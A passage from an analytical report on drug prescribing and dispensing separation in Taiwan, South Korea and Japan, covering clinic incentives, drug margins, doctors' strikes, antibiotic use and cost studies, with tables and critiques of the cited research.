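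The estimates evidently depend a great deal on method and sample. Brian Chen's earlier work on the same reform, *Physician Ownership of Non-Physician Medical Services*, put the fall at clinics without a pharmacist at close to 30% and found that the policy ended up applying to 17% of clinics. His later work with Gertler and Yang put the fall at 7.1% and the share of clinics at about 40%.

The two studies also differ on how many clinics had a pharmacist before the reform. Chou and colleagues found almost none. Chen and colleagues say "more than half" in their introduction, but their data show 35%. The larger figure may be a share of visits, because the clinics with pharmacists were bigger and accounted for 59% of the visits sampled. Some clinics outside the first four cities may also have hired early because they expected the reform. The studies' figures after the reform are much closer. By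 2000, about 60% of the clinics in the national sample had a pharmacist, compared with 64% in the four cities.

Chen and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier results. They report a 12% fall in drug costs "conditional on a prescription", measured nine months after the reform. The 12% is the fall in spending per visit, including visits without any drug, and it comes from the three-month comparison. A reader who accepted their description would mistakenly add the 12% to the drop in prescribing and get a total of about 28%. They also leave out Taichung and Chiayi, where the effect was largest.

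A lasting cut in drug spending of around 7–10% seems the most reasonable estimate for clinics that lost their margin and could not get it back. The 36% figure comes from two cities over three months, and nobody has shown that the effect lasted. Both studies support the more important finding that clinics with an on-site pharmacist carried on much as before.

### When was a pharmacist worth hiring?

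A pharmacist costs a clinic about the same whether it sees 300 patients a month or 3,000, while the margin grows with every patient. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a clinic therefore hires when

monthly visits > F ÷ (profit per visit with a pharmacist − profit per visit without one)

where F is the monthly cost of the pharmacist. Profit per visit covers drugs and other services such as scans, so any extra scans that a doctor would order after losing the margin make hiring slightly less attractive.

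Pharmacists earned about US$625 a month on average in 1997. If half of drug fees were profit, as unofficial estimates suggested, an average visit with US$3.20 of drugs earned the clinic US$1.60. A clinic that dispensed also kept the old dispensing fee of US$0.32, but gave up the extra US$0.80 for consultations. Its gain from dispensing was 1.60 + 0.32 − 0.80 = US$1.12 a visit, so it needed 625 ÷ 1.12, or about 560 visits a month, to cover a pharmacist's salary.

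This is too low, because clinics without a pharmacist went on dispensing to exempt patients. In Taipei and Kaohsiung they still supplied the drugs at 51% of visits, compared with 96% at clinics with a pharmacist. Hiring therefore won back the margin at only 45% of visits, which is worth about US$0.51 when averaged over all of them, and the threshold rises to roughly 1,200 visits. In Taichung and Chiayi, where the corresponding figures were 33% and 97%, it is closer to 900. The clinics' actual decisions in the four cities look like this:

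| Visits per month | Clinics | Share with an on-site pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Under 400 | 263 | 8% |
| 400–799 | 328 | 37% |
| 800–1,199 | 256 | 61% |
| 1,200–1,599 | 252 | 78% |
| 1,600–1,999 | 193 | 89% |
| 2,000 or more | 552 | 94% |

The share of clinics hiring a pharmacist first exceeds half in the band from 800 to 1,199 visits, close to the threshold we calculated. The close match is partly luck. The calculation ignores rebates, which would lower the threshold, and the cost of space and refrigeration, which would raise it. It also assumes a full-time salary at the 1997 rate. Average pay had reached US$1,870 by 2001, probably in part because so many clinics were hiring, and at that rate the threshold would be three times as high. Still, the steady rise in the share from 8% to 94% is what one would expect if clinics were weighing a fixed cost against a profit on each visit.

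The exemption therefore favoured large clinics. The small clinics that Chang Poya had proposed to protect mostly lost their margin, while the busiest clinics, with the most drugs to sell, kept theirs. *Impact of the Separation of Drug Prescribing and Dispensing Policy*, a study of claims from 1996 to 2000, found the same pattern. Clinics nationwide let patients take few prescriptions elsewhere, and those prescriptions came disproportionately from clinics with fewer doctors and fewer patients. The study recommended paying doctors more for releasing prescriptions and cutting the profit on drugs.

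The threshold formula shows why that might work. If the government had added NT$50 to the consultation fee instead of NT$25, the gain from dispensing would have fallen from US$1.12 to US$0.32 a visit in the simple version of the calculation, and a clinic would have needed about 1,950 visits a month to justify a pharmacist instead of 560. But the insurer would also have paid the higher fee to clinics that were going to release their prescriptions anyway.

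### The rule in 2026

The exemption has lasted. From 1999 to 2010, between 60% and 70% of clinics had their own pharmacy. In 2016, Chen, Lee and colleagues counted 8,688 pharmacists working at 6,020 clinics, which were 52% of all clinics. Around two-thirds of psychiatry, eye and skin clinics employed a pharmacist, compared with only 11% of rehabilitation clinics and 5% of plastic surgery clinics, where treatment depends much less on drugs. The share was 44% among clinics with four or more doctors, lower than among smaller practices. Chen, Lee and colleagues suspect that some of these larger clinics work with a pharmacy next door, similar to the gateway pharmacies discussed later.

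Article 37 of the Pharmaceutical Affairs Act requires a pharmacist to dispense drugs, although an assistant pharmacist may dispense those that contain no narcotics. The latest amendments to the Act, of 4 March 2026, deal mostly with drug shortages and did not change this rule. A doctor who breaks it faces a fine of between NT$30,000 and NT$2 million. The article does not restrict who may employ the pharmacist, so a clinic can hire one and still profit from the drugs it dispenses.

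The main legal challenge has come from doctors who want to dispense without a pharmacist. Taipei fined the head of a women's clinic NT$30,000, and she took her case to Taiwan's constitutional justices. In Interpretation No. 778 (June 2019), the justices upheld the limit on dispensing by doctors as a proportionate restriction on the freedom to work. But they struck down the health authorities' narrow definition of an urgent case because it was stricter than the law. Yu Wan-nan (2019), who teaches law and chairs a pharmacy reform association, objects that the justices treated dispensing as an inherent right of doctors, when earlier rulings had called it pharmacists' work. Yu also examines whether Taiwan could move from two tracks to one.

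The government does not seem to expect that soon. In a workforce projection for Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, clinics employ the equivalent of 7,867 full-time pharmacy staff in 2032, and pharmacies employ 10,749.

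## What happened in South Korea, where the separation was compulsory?

From 1 July 2000, South Korean clinics and hospitals could no longer dispense to outpatients, even by hiring a pharmacist, as most Taiwanese clinics did. Chung and Kim, in *Interest Groups' Influence over Drug Pricing Policy Reform in South Korea*, call this a separation of medical institutions from pharmacies, since the law also kept pharmacies out of clinic and hospital buildings. Hospitals closed their outpatient dispensaries. Pharmacists lost the right to prescribe but could still sell products such as antacids and painkillers without a prescription.

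South Korea's law went further than Taiwan's, but its effects are harder to measure. It applied to almost the whole country on the same day, so there was no comparison group like Hsinchu and Tainan, the Taiwanese cities that had not yet begun separation. The government also changed drug prices and doctors' fees at about the same time.

### Thirty-seven years of delay

Korean officials first discussed separation in 1963, according to Kim and Ruger. They had a broad plan by the late 1980s and a starting date of July 1991, which the legislature postponed. In December 1993 the health ministry set July 1999 as the final date, but the doctors' and pharmacists' associations forced another delay.

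Chung and Kim describe an unspoken bargain in which officials kept doctors' fees low and let doctors make up the difference by selling drugs. One study found that the average fee in 1997 covered about 65% of the cost of care, and in 1998 a doctor received about US$33 for a normal delivery. Officials tolerated the drug sales because higher fees would have been unpopular with voters who already thought doctors were rich, and few people understood how doctors profited from drugs.

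The bargain broke down after Kim Dae-jung became president in February 1998. His party lacked a majority in the National Assembly, so he turned to civic groups to win over the public. Groups with ties to the party's health reform committee announced that doctors' drug margins were costing the insurance system as much as 1.28 trillion won (US$1.06 billion), about 13% of spending on treatment. The press attacked doctors, and campaigners held rallies against the margin. In Chung and Kim's view, the campaigners ignored the fact that the margin made up for doctors' low fees.

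### Removing the lawful margin first

The government tried to remove the margin on drugs before it separated prescribing from dispensing. Until November 1999, the insurer paid an official price for each drug and the buyer kept any discount, much as in Japan. From 15 November, the insurer repaid the "actual transaction price", which was what the clinic, hospital or pharmacy had paid for the drug.

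Officials had planned a different version for more than two years. Suppose clinics pay between 70 and 80 won for a tablet, and 75 on average. Under the original plan, the insurer would have paid every clinic the average of 75 won. A clinic that bought at 70 would have kept 5 won, and such bargaining would have lowered the average over time. Under the version the government adopted, the insurer repays each clinic its own purchase price, up to a ceiling equal to the average price in the previous period. A clinic that pays 70 gets back 70, so it gains nothing by bargaining, and the supplier has a strong incentive to charge the full 75.

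Chung and Kim attribute the change of plan to lobbying by drug companies. Kim and Ruger report that the new system cut the prices the insurer paid by an average of 31% between 1999 and 2000. The average reported price then settled at 99.2% of the average ceiling. In 2014 the government restored part of the reward for bargaining by letting clinics, hospitals and pharmacies keep 10–30% of what they saved by buying below the ceiling (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Cost Containment and Price Policies on Pharmaceutical Expenditure*).

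Doctors therefore had no lawful drug margin for the seven and a half months before separation began. Some kept an unlawful one, since wholesalers bought drugs at 5 to 85% below the ceiling price and allegedly invoiced clinics at the full price. Comparing spring 2000 with spring 2001 can show what happened when doctors stopped handling drugs and lost any hidden discount, but not the effect of losing the official margin, which had already ended.

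| Date | Change that could affect prescribing |
|---|---|
| November 1999 | Insurer repays the actual purchase price of drugs |
| July 2000 | Separation begins; the price of a new drug now follows the average in seven rich countries |
| Around 2000 | Five increases in doctors' fees |
| 2001 | Government begins reviewing how often each doctor prescribes antibiotics for colds and similar infections |
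| 2006 | Government publishes the results of these reviews |

### The strikes and what they cost

About 40,000 doctors demonstrated in February 2000, and strikes followed in April, June, August and October. More than 90% of clinics joined one of the strikes, and junior doctors at teaching hospitals stayed on strike for over four months. *Medicine and Society* (2004), published in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, gives lost profit on drugs as the first reason. Doctors had lost their legal profit margin on drugs in November 1999, and separation was about to take away their drug sales too.

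In *Pharmaceutical reform and physician strikes in Korea*, Kwon (2003) concludes that the strikes forced the government to change critical parts of the reform and raise fees substantially. Doctors kept the right to sell injectable drugs. Kim (2001) writes in *A Reflection on the Struggles 2000 around the Separation of Prescribing* that doctors also obtained a promise to revise the law and an apology for a policy the government had not properly prepared. Kwon blames the high cost of the reform partly on the lack of a plan for carrying it out and partly on the government's failure to convince patients they would benefit.

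Sources differ on the size of the fee increase, probably because they count different fees. Kim and Ruger report that the ministry authorised a 72% rise in consultation fees and a fivefold rise in prescribing fees for 2000, but later in the same article they put the rise in prescription charges at 69%. Chung and Kim give a total of 44% over five increases. If fees had covered 65% of costs, a 44% rise would bring them to about 94%, ignoring any growth in costs since 1997. By that estimate, the government ended up openly paying doctors for most of the shortfall it had earlier let them recover from drugs.

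Clinics gained from the settlement. Their average annual income rose from 299 million won in 1998 to 338 million in 2001, while pharmacies' average income rose from 60 million to 305 million. These figures are probably revenue rather than profit, because a pharmacy's estimated profit rose by only 23 to 87 million won. A clinic's estimated profit rose by 50 to 83 million, more than its income did, which makes sense if clinics no longer had to buy drugs. Hospitals fared worse than clinics, as their fees changed by between −4% and +10% while clinic fees rose by up to 33%, and many hospital doctors left to open or join clinics.

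The insurer had to pay for all this and for pharmacies' dispensing fees. The government raised insurance premiums by 9% in 2000. In 2001 the insurer's payments rose by 32%, which left it with a record deficit.

### Fewer antibiotics for viral illness

In the most informative study of prescribing, published in 2005, Sylvia Park, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues examined 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 primary care clinics before and after the reform. They sorted the episodes by whether the recorded illness was viral or bacterial. AHRQ, the US government agency that helped fund the study, summarizes the main results in *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*.

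| Patients prescribed an antibiotic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral illness | 80.8% | 72.8% | −8.0 points |
| Bacterial illness | 91.6% | 89.7% | −1.9 points |

Antibiotics kill bacteria and do nothing against viruses. Antibiotic prescribing fell by 8.0 points for viral illnesses but only 1.9 points for bacterial ones. The falls should have been similar if doctors had simply become reluctant to prescribe, or if patients had found the trip to a pharmacy too much trouble. The gap of 6.1 points is a rough difference-in-differences estimate of how much more doctors cut back on needless antibiotics than on useful ones. The clinics also prescribed fewer drugs of other kinds.

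The bacterial cases are not a true comparison group, however, because doctors lost the sale of those antibiotics too. Anything that discouraged antibiotics specifically for colds would produce the same pattern, and the reform followed years of public argument about antibiotic misuse. The doctor also decides how to record the illness, and one who wants to justify an antibiotic can write down tonsillitis instead of a cold. According to Kim and Ruger's account of the same study, the number of different antibiotics and other drugs per episode fell by about as much for bacterial illness as for viral. The change therefore differed between the two in whether patients got an antibiotic, but not in how many kinds of drug they got.

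Injections give another reason for caution. The share of hospital patients prescribed one fell from 12% to 6% around 2001, according to government figures that Kim and Ruger cite, even though doctors could still sell injections after the strikes. Something other than the loss of sales must have caused that fall, and it may have affected antibiotic prescribing too.

After separation, doctors still prescribed antibiotics to 73% of patients with viral illness, though they no longer sold the drugs. Even if separation caused the whole fall in such prescribing, profit from dispensing evidently explained only a small part of the overprescribing. The rest must have come from habit, patients' expectations, caution about a missed infection or payments by drug companies, none of which separation directly addresses.

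### Dearer drugs

Doctors prescribed slightly fewer drugs but chose more expensive ones. According to Kim and Ruger, high-price drugs rose from 26.0% of outpatient prescriptions at clinics in March 2000 to 34.4% in March 2001, and from 59.4% to 73.2% at the largest hospitals. They also cite a ministry figure in which use of high-price brands rose from 26% to 54% of patients over almost the same months. That must be a different measure, and the smaller increase is safer to rely on. Foreign companies' share of the drug market rose from 9.6% in 1999 to 22.7% in 2000, although separation was in force for only half of that year.

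Hidden discounts may explain why doctors with nothing to gain from a sale moved to costlier products. The lawful margin had gone before March 2000, so its removal can't be the direct cause. Kwon describes a Korean industry that had relied on offering doctors high margins instead of good drugs. A doctor who had preferred a local copy for its discount had no reason to keep choosing it once a pharmacy bought the stock. This is the reverse of what happened with generics in Japan, because Korean doctors gave up the cheaper version when it no longer earned them more.

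Chung and Kim add that patients, now that they held written prescriptions, could compare them with other people's, and many asked their clinic for the brands that the big hospitals used. Doctors had no reason to refuse, because the cost fell on someone else. Iizuka similarly found that Japanese doctors who do not dispense are less attentive to what patients are charged. The new pricing rule for innovative drugs, which took effect on the same day as separation, also made those drugs more profitable to promote. These causes could all have operated at once, and no one has measured their separate effects. Some patients may also have got better medicine, though Kim and Ruger say that equally good cheaper drugs were often available.

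We can't split the change in drug costs into volume and price using Kim and Ruger's figures. They report that the average number of drugs per case fell from 6.09 in 1999 to 5.80 in 2001, a drop of about 5%, while drug cost "per episode" rose by 11.8%, from 1,170 to 1,308 won. But 1,170 won was only about a dollar, far too little for six drugs taken over several days. Kim, Koo and colleagues found that city clinics spent an average of about 6,900 won on drugs per prescription for colds and similar infections in 2008–2010. The 1,170 won may be the cost of a day's treatment or of a single drug, and without knowing which, we can't divide it by the number of drugs to get a price. If it is a daily cost, it also leaves out the longer prescriptions that Kim and Ruger say doctors began to write.

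A much larger figure in Chung and Kim's article isn't usable either. They report that drug spending per outpatient claim rose by 127% in 2000 and by another 80% in 2001, which together would be a fourfold increase. But according to Kim and Ruger, the insurer's total drug spending rose by about 25% in 2001. For both figures to be right, the number of claims would have had to fall by nearly a third that year. More likely, what counted as a claim changed when pharmacies began billing for drugs that clinics had previously included in their own bills.

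### Total spending and uninsured services

After 2001 the insurer's drug spending doubled in five years.

| Insurer's drug spending | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion won | 4.18 | 5.58 | 8.40 |
| Share of all insurance payments | 23.5% | 27.2% | 29.4% |

That is an average increase of 15% a year. These figures show little about the effect of separation itself, because an ageing population and new treatments raised drug spending in many countries. Critics of the reform emphasize them because the government had promised savings. Drugs' share of national health spending before the reform is also uncertain. Kim and Ruger put it at 31%, while Kim, Koo and colleagues put it at 22% in 1999. If the first figure is right, the share fell after the reform and then recovered. If the second is right, it rose steadily.

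A later breakdown shows what kept costs rising. Kwon, Yang and Godman (2015), in *Key components of increased drug expenditure in South Korea*, split the growth in insured drug spending from 2006 to 2010 into three factors:

growth in spending = change in prices × change in quantity × shift to dearer drugs

1.43 = 0.86 × 1.26 × 1.32

Prices of existing drugs fell by 14% and the quantity rose by 26%. The shift to more expensive products had the largest effect and would have raised spending by 32% on its own. Drugs new to the market accounted for only 17% of the total increase, so most of the shift was between products doctors could already prescribe. Ogura and Hagino found the same pattern of falling prices and more expensive choices in Japan in the 1990s, when doctors still dispensed most drugs. Separation may have sped up the shift to expensive drugs in Korea in 2000, but the same shift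 evidently happens without it too.

Hospitals also turned to services that insurance did not cover, for which they could set their own fees. Kim and Ruger report that between 1999 and 2001 the share of profits from uninsured services rose from 19% to 26% at general hospitals and from 21% to 30% at smaller ones. This seems to fit the overtreatment model, in which a doctor who loses the profit on drugs orders more scans.

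These percentages would have risen even if hospitals had provided no extra services. If a general hospital makes a profit of 100, including 19 from uninsured care, and losing drug sales reduces the total to 73, the same 19 becomes 26% of its profit. Kim and Ruger also report that patients' own spending on uninsured services increased greatly, which suggests that some of the growth was real. How much of it replaced lost drug income is unknown.

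### Places where the law did not apply

South Korea exempted some areas where separation would have been a hardship, including islands and rural districts without a clinic, places where the clinic and the pharmacy were more than a kilometre apart, and some military zones. Pharmacists in these areas may still supply drugs without a doctor's prescription. *Consumption of pharmaceutical drugs in exception region of separation for drug prescribing* (Yuk, Han and colleagues, 2015) used purchase records from 2011 to 2013 to compare 309 pharmacies in the exempt areas with 16,146 elsewhere.

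After adjustment for factors including the pharmacist's age and sex, the pharmacy's size and the region's income, the share of a pharmacy's drug spending that went on painkillers and anti-inflammatory drugs was 3.2 percentage points higher in exempt areas. The share for steroids, hormones that suppress inflammation and can do harm with long use, was 0.7 points higher. The shares for antibiotics and psychiatric drugs did not clearly differ.

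Before any adjustment, painkillers and anti-inflammatories made up 15.2% of purchases by pharmacies in exempt areas and 9.3% of other pharmacies' purchases. But pharmacies in exempt areas bought only about a quarter as much medicine overall, so on average they spent less than half as much on these drugs. By the same calculation, they spent roughly as much on steroids as other pharmacies did, despite their much smaller business, which is a better reason for concern. Still, these are remote places where half of the pharmacists are over 65, and their customers may well be older and have more painful joints. Yuk and colleagues had no data from before the law, so they could not tell whether the differences began with the exemption.

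The study is mainly evidence about pharmacists who prescribe, which was half of the problem in Korea but largely absent in Taiwan and Japan. The antibiotic result is a little surprising, because before 2000 pharmacists were as notorious as doctors for handing out antibiotics.

### Did antibiotic use fall or rise?

Some sources report that antibiotic use in South Korea has halved since the reform, others that it has fallen sharply for colds, and others that it has risen to one of the highest levels among rich countries. Most of the disagreement arises because the sources use two different measures. The prescribing rate is the percentage of patients who get an antibiotic. Volume is the number of standard daily doses per 1,000 people per day, so a volume of 20 means about 2% of the population is taking an antibiotic on an average day.

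*Changes in Antimicrobial Usage Patterns in Korea* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) calculated the volume of antimicrobial use from the insurance records of about a million people. It also cites an earlier study that spans the reform. *Antibiotic use in South Korea from 2007 to 2014* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2017) used insurance claims for almost the whole population.

| Daily doses per 1,000 people | Earlier study | Sample of a million people | Whole population |
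|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 28.1 | | |
| 1999 | 30.8 | | |
| 2001 | 19.8 | | |
| 2002 | 17.0 | 15.9 | |
| 2007 | | 20.5 | 23.5 |
| 2013 | | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| 2014 | | | 27.7 |

The last two series differ in level by 10–15% where they overlap, but both rise. Together, the three series show a steep fall around the reform, followed by a long recovery. By 2018 volume had reached 29.8, close to its 1999 level and, according to Kim, Koo and colleagues, the third highest among the OECD countries.

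If Sylvia Park's team was right that the share of viral patients getting an antibiotic fell by about a tenth, doctors' changed habits cannot explain all of the initial 45% fall between 1999 and 2002. The end of pharmacists' sales without a prescription could explain much of the rest, if the earlier study counted those sales. Yuk and colleagues' finding on exempt areas does not support this explanation, but it comes from a few small pharmacies a decade later.

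By contrast, the antibiotic prescribing rate for colds and similar infections fell from 73.3% in 2002 to 43.4% in 2014. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016) attributes the fall to the separation law and later policies. But these figures start two years after separation, so they leave out any immediate effect, such as the fall that Sylvia Park's team found. By 2002 the government was already reviewing doctors' prescribing for colds. In the sample of a million people, antibiotic volume for these infections dropped by a fifth in 2006, the year the government published doctors' prescribing rates. The reviews and the publication of rates are more likely causes of the fall after 2002 than separation.

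Doctors also seem to have changed the diagnoses they recorded. The published rates covered colds, sore throats and tonsillitis but left out bronchitis. Tonsillitis was the most commonly recorded respiratory infection in 2005, but by 2009 it was bronchitis. According to Kim, Park and colleagues, volume for the infections covered by the published rates fell by 1.3 daily doses between 2002 and 2013, from 4.9 to 3.6. Volume for all other respiratory illness rose from 4.1 to 8.1, about three times as much as the published group lost. Some of that increase must be extra treatment, since relabelling alone would have left the total unchanged.

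Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that the growing number of old people may explain the rise in total volume. That can't be the whole explanation, because Park, Han and colleagues found that use rose in every age group between 2007 and 2014, including from 47 to 59 daily doses per 1,000 among children aged six and under. Resistance in important bacteria such as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, did not fall significantly between 2000 and 2013. The government has since turned to guidelines and programmes in hospitals. A 2026 poster from PPRI, a network of public authorities concerned with drug pricing, reports that 154 institutions had joined a national system for comparing their antibiotic use by that April.

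### Who chooses the brand?

The 2000 law stopped doctors from selling drugs but still let them choose which company's version of a drug to prescribe. Korean prescriptions normally name a brand, so manufacturers still had to win over doctors, and many did so with rebates. In 2025 and 2026 a dispute broke out over having doctors prescribe the active ingredient instead. A doctor would write "amoxicillin", for example, and the pharmacist would choose which company's amoxicillin to supply.

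The immediate reason was a shortage of drugs, which had patients going from one pharmacy to the next in search of a particular brand. On 2 September 2025 Jang Jong-tae, a member of the National Assembly for the ruling Democratic Party, introduced a bill to make ingredient names compulsory for drugs in unstable supply, with penalties for doctors who did not comply. Dailypharm, a Korean trade newspaper, explains that a body of public and private representatives would decide which drugs qualified. By February 2026 three such bills were pending, as reported by Lee (2026), in *Will the NA pass the 'mandatory INN prescription' bill?*. (INN stands for international nonproprietary name, the standard name of an ingredient.)

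According to Dailypharm, opponents of Jang's bill argue that it would infringe patients' right to know what they are taking, endanger public health and leave it unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong. Doctors have also opposed a milder measure that makes it easier for pharmacists to replace the prescribed brand with an equivalent and report the change afterwards. They even objected strongly to renaming the practice "generic name substitution". The measure still passed, and since 2 February 2026 pharmacists have been able to report substitutions through a government network.

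Doctors and pharmacists both have money at stake as well as principle. Manufacturers want to please whoever chooses the brand, so prescribing by ingredient name would probably shift rebates from doctors to pharmacists. Pharmacists would then both choose and sell the drug, but they would choose only between equivalent versions, not whether the patient needs it. That is much less power than doctors lost in 2000. Letting pharmacists choose could even save money if they kept part of what they saved by buying cheaply, as the 2014 scheme allowed.

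The Democratic Party wanted to pass the bills before the 2026 local elections. *INN prescribing bill may be resubmitted to April subcommittee* (Lee, 2026) reported on 6 April that the Korean Medical Association had threatened to mobilise all its members. Later that month, the National Assembly's health committee left the bills off its agenda for the second month in a row, according to Dailypharm.

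## What happened in Japan, where doctors were paid to give up dispensing?

After its law of 1874 failed, Japan never again ordered doctors to stop selling drugs, but changed what they earned instead. In 1974 the government raised the fee from 100 yen to 500 for writing a prescription that the patient takes to an outside pharmacy. It also repeatedly cut official drug prices, so doctors who went on dispensing made less on each drug. Dispensing by doctors is still legal, although *Community pharmacy transformation under universal health coverage* (Urakawa, Kubota and colleagues, 2026) lists Japan's separation as mandatory in a table comparing countries.

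The higher fee had little effect at first. In fiscal 1989, fifteen years after the increase, outside pharmacies filled only 11.3% of prescriptions, according to Urakawa and colleagues. Most of the growth came in the next two decades. The table's rates for 1990 to 2019 come from *Demonstration of autonomous fixed‐wing drone delivery of prescribed medications in remote islands* (Miyata, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025). The margin is the average discount off the list price in the health ministry's price surveys, which cover sales to pharmacies as well as to doctors.

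| Year | Prescriptions filled outside | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 12% | 23.1% (1991) |
| 2000 | 40% | 9.5% (1999) |
| 2010 | 63% | 8.4% (2009) |
| 2019 | 75% | 8.0% |
| 2023 | 80% | 6.0% |
| 2025 | 82% | 4.8% |

The rate is an estimate, because it depends on how many visits end with a drug. 日本薬剤師会, the Japan Pharmaceutical Association, calculates it as

rate = prescriptions received by pharmacies ÷ (66.9% of doctors' outpatient visits + 8.6% of dentists' visits)

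For fiscal 2025 that is 857 million ÷ 1,043 million, or 82.2%, against 82.1% the year before. Growth has almost stopped.

Some doctors still dispense because their patients have no pharmacy nearby. Hisaka Island, where Miyata and colleagues tested drone deliveries, has 266 residents and a clinic but no pharmacist. Remoteness doesn't explain the national pattern, though. The rate is 94.0% in Akita, a rural northern prefecture, but only 74.9% in Osaka and 71.7% in Kyoto. Wakayama, just south of Osaka, has the lowest rate at 66.6%.

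### How price cuts shrank the margin

The health ministry's outline of the April 2026 revision keeps the 1990s pricing formula, with consumption tax added, but the "reasonable zone" has shrunk from 15% in 1992 to 2%. Tamura's *Margin Rate Rule* gives the example of a drug listed at 100 yen whose purchase price falls to 90 yen. Excluding tax, the next revision cuts the list price to 92 yen, which reduces the margin from 10 yen to 2 yen.

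According to Tamura, the government wants similar margins on all drugs so that doctors have no reason to favour the more profitable ones. Margins still differ. In the ministry's survey of September 2025 sales, the average margin was 3.6% on brand-name drugs with no generic competitor, 9.6% on brands that had one, and 8.7% on generics. When several companies sell the same substance, they start discounting again after each price cut.

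Tamura also argues that the rule keeps prices high by discouraging discounts. This result comes from a theoretical model in which each manufacturer has a monopoly, an assumption that fits patented drugs better than generics.

The government has also begun revising drug prices more often. In 2016 it decided to survey prices every year instead of every two years, and to cut the prices of heavily discounted drugs in the years between regular revisions. The April 2026 revision lowered drug spending by 4.02%, and ministers have agreed on another for fiscal 2027. According to *JLSW Monday Digest #119 (2026/12/07)* (Japan Life Sciences Weekly, 2026), the margin under discussion for that revision was the smallest on record by December 2026, and some parties wanted to freeze the cut.

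### Was it the fee or the margin?

Because the government raised the fee and cut the margin over the same decades, no one can cleanly separate their effects. The timing suggests that the margin mattered more in the 1990s. After the fee rise of 1974, doctors still filled nearly nine in ten prescriptions. But the share filled by outside pharmacies more than tripled in the ten years when the margin fell by more than half.

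Doctors now lose little by giving up dispensing, and this is due far more to the cuts in drug prices than to the present difference in fees. Under the fee schedule in force from June 2024 to May 2026, a doctor normally received 600 yen for an outside prescription. A doctor who dispensed received 420 yen for prescribing and 110 for dispensing, apart from a few small extras, so giving up dispensing brought in only 70 yen more in fees. In fiscal 2025 the drugs on an average pharmacy prescription cost 7,144 yen. A margin of 4.8% on those drugs is 343 yen, and a clinic would have to pay for staff, storage and expired stock out of it. At the 1991 margin of 23.1%, the same drugs would have left the clinic 1,650 yen.

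This explanation works less well after 2000. The margin barely moved between 1999 and 2019, yet the share of prescriptions filled at outside pharmacies rose from 40% to 75%. Doctors may have been slow to respond. An older doctor who already had a dispensary and a trained assistant could keep dispensing until retirement, while a new clinic had little reason to set one up.

Pharmacies also became easier to reach, many of them at clinic doors and hospital gates. According to Gunma Prefecture's statistics, the number of pharmacies there rose from 469 in fiscal 1990 to 877 in 2015, while the separation rate rose from 6.1% to 58.2%. More pharmacies make it easier for a doctor to stop dispensing, and more outside prescriptions attract more pharmacies, so the process can continue after the original incentive has weakened.

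Local conditions must matter too. Gunma's rate was 29.5% in 2000, about ten points below the national rate, and fees and list prices cannot explain the gap because they are the same across Japan.

### Cheaper drugs where more doctors have stopped dispensing

The government expected separation to reduce duplicate prescriptions and prescribing for profit, but there was little early evidence that it did. One study of four districts found that drug charges fell by 10–20% in three and rose in the fourth. Another study, of 24 hospitals and clinics, reached no conclusion.

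Yokoi and Tashiro (2014), in *Influence of the Separation of Prescription and Dispensation of Medicine*, made use of the differences between Japan's 47 prefectures. For fiscal 2011 they took the average cost of a day's oral medicine on prescriptions filled at pharmacies, which was 261 yen. They then tested whether it varied with the outside-dispensing rate, the use of generics and the share of residents aged 75 or over. At their exchange rate of 100 yen to the dollar, the result was

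daily cost in yen = 360 − 0.70 × outside rate − 2.90 × generic rate + 1.16 × share aged 75 or over

with each rate in percent. If one prefecture's outside rate was 10 points higher than another's and the two were otherwise alike, its daily cost was about 7 yen lower, or 2.7%. The links with separation and generics were statistically significant and the link with age was not. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between prefectures.

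Per percentage point, generic use reduced drug costs about four times as much as outside dispensing did. Yokoi and Tashiro conclude that the two are equally effective, but the overall effects look equal only because outside-dispensing rates varied about four times as much between prefectures as generic rates did.

A larger problem is that the cost figures cover only prescriptions filled at pharmacies, leaving out drugs dispensed by doctors. The study therefore compares the cost of pharmacy prescriptions in places where many doctors have stopped dispensing with the cost in places where fewer have. It does not compare the cost of drugs sold by doctors with the cost of drugs sold by pharmacists.

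That difference could arise without any doctor changing a prescription. Yokoi and Tashiro note in a later paper, *Japanese Community Pharmacists’ Dispensing Influences Medicine Price Reduction more than Prescription Numbers* (2015), that large, technically advanced hospitals were mostly the first to send patients to outside pharmacies. Suppose hospital patients' drugs cost 350 yen a day and clinic patients' drugs cost 220. In a prefecture where pharmacies receive 50 prescriptions from hospitals and 50 from clinics, the average is 285 yen. If another 50 clinic patients start going to pharmacies, the average falls to 263 yen, even though each patient's drugs cost the same as before.

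The regression also leaves out differences between prefectures in income, illness and number of doctors. The outside rate may be inaccurate too, because the pharmacists' association assumes that doctors in every prefecture prescribe at the same share of visits. A prefecture whose doctors prescribe less often will look less separated than it is.

Yokoi and Tashiro's second study, *Prescription, Dispensation, and Generic Medicine Replacement Ratios* (2015), repeated the analysis for fiscal 2013 by type of product, and it gives a further reason to suspect the mix of patients.

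| Product | Average daily cost (yen) | Difference where the outside rate is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Oral medicines | 256 | −2.5% |
| Injections for home use | 11.3 | −8% |
| Devices such as needles | 0.74 | −11% |
| Patches, eye drops and other external medicines | 36 | no clear difference |

The relative difference was largest for injections and devices. Diabetics need insulin and needles whoever sells them, so doctors are unlikely to have oversold needles enough to explain a difference of 11%. Switching to generics is also an unlikely explanation, because few generic injections were on the market. The pattern is what one would expect if pharmacies in the more separated prefectures saw a smaller proportion of seriously ill patients.

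Yokoi and Tashiro's explanation for external medicines is persuasive. About 70% of sales were mild painkilling patches, which patients ask for by habit and sometimes stockpile or give to acquaintances. Insurance makes them cheaper on prescription than at a drugstore. Taking away the doctor's profit changes little when the demand comes from the patient.

### Fewer drugs, or cheaper ones?

Separation could lower the daily cost by reducing the number of drugs on a prescription or the price of each one. Yokoi and Tashiro's third study tested these two effects separately with data from 2012 to 2014. An average prescription had 2.95 drugs a day, at about 85 yen each.

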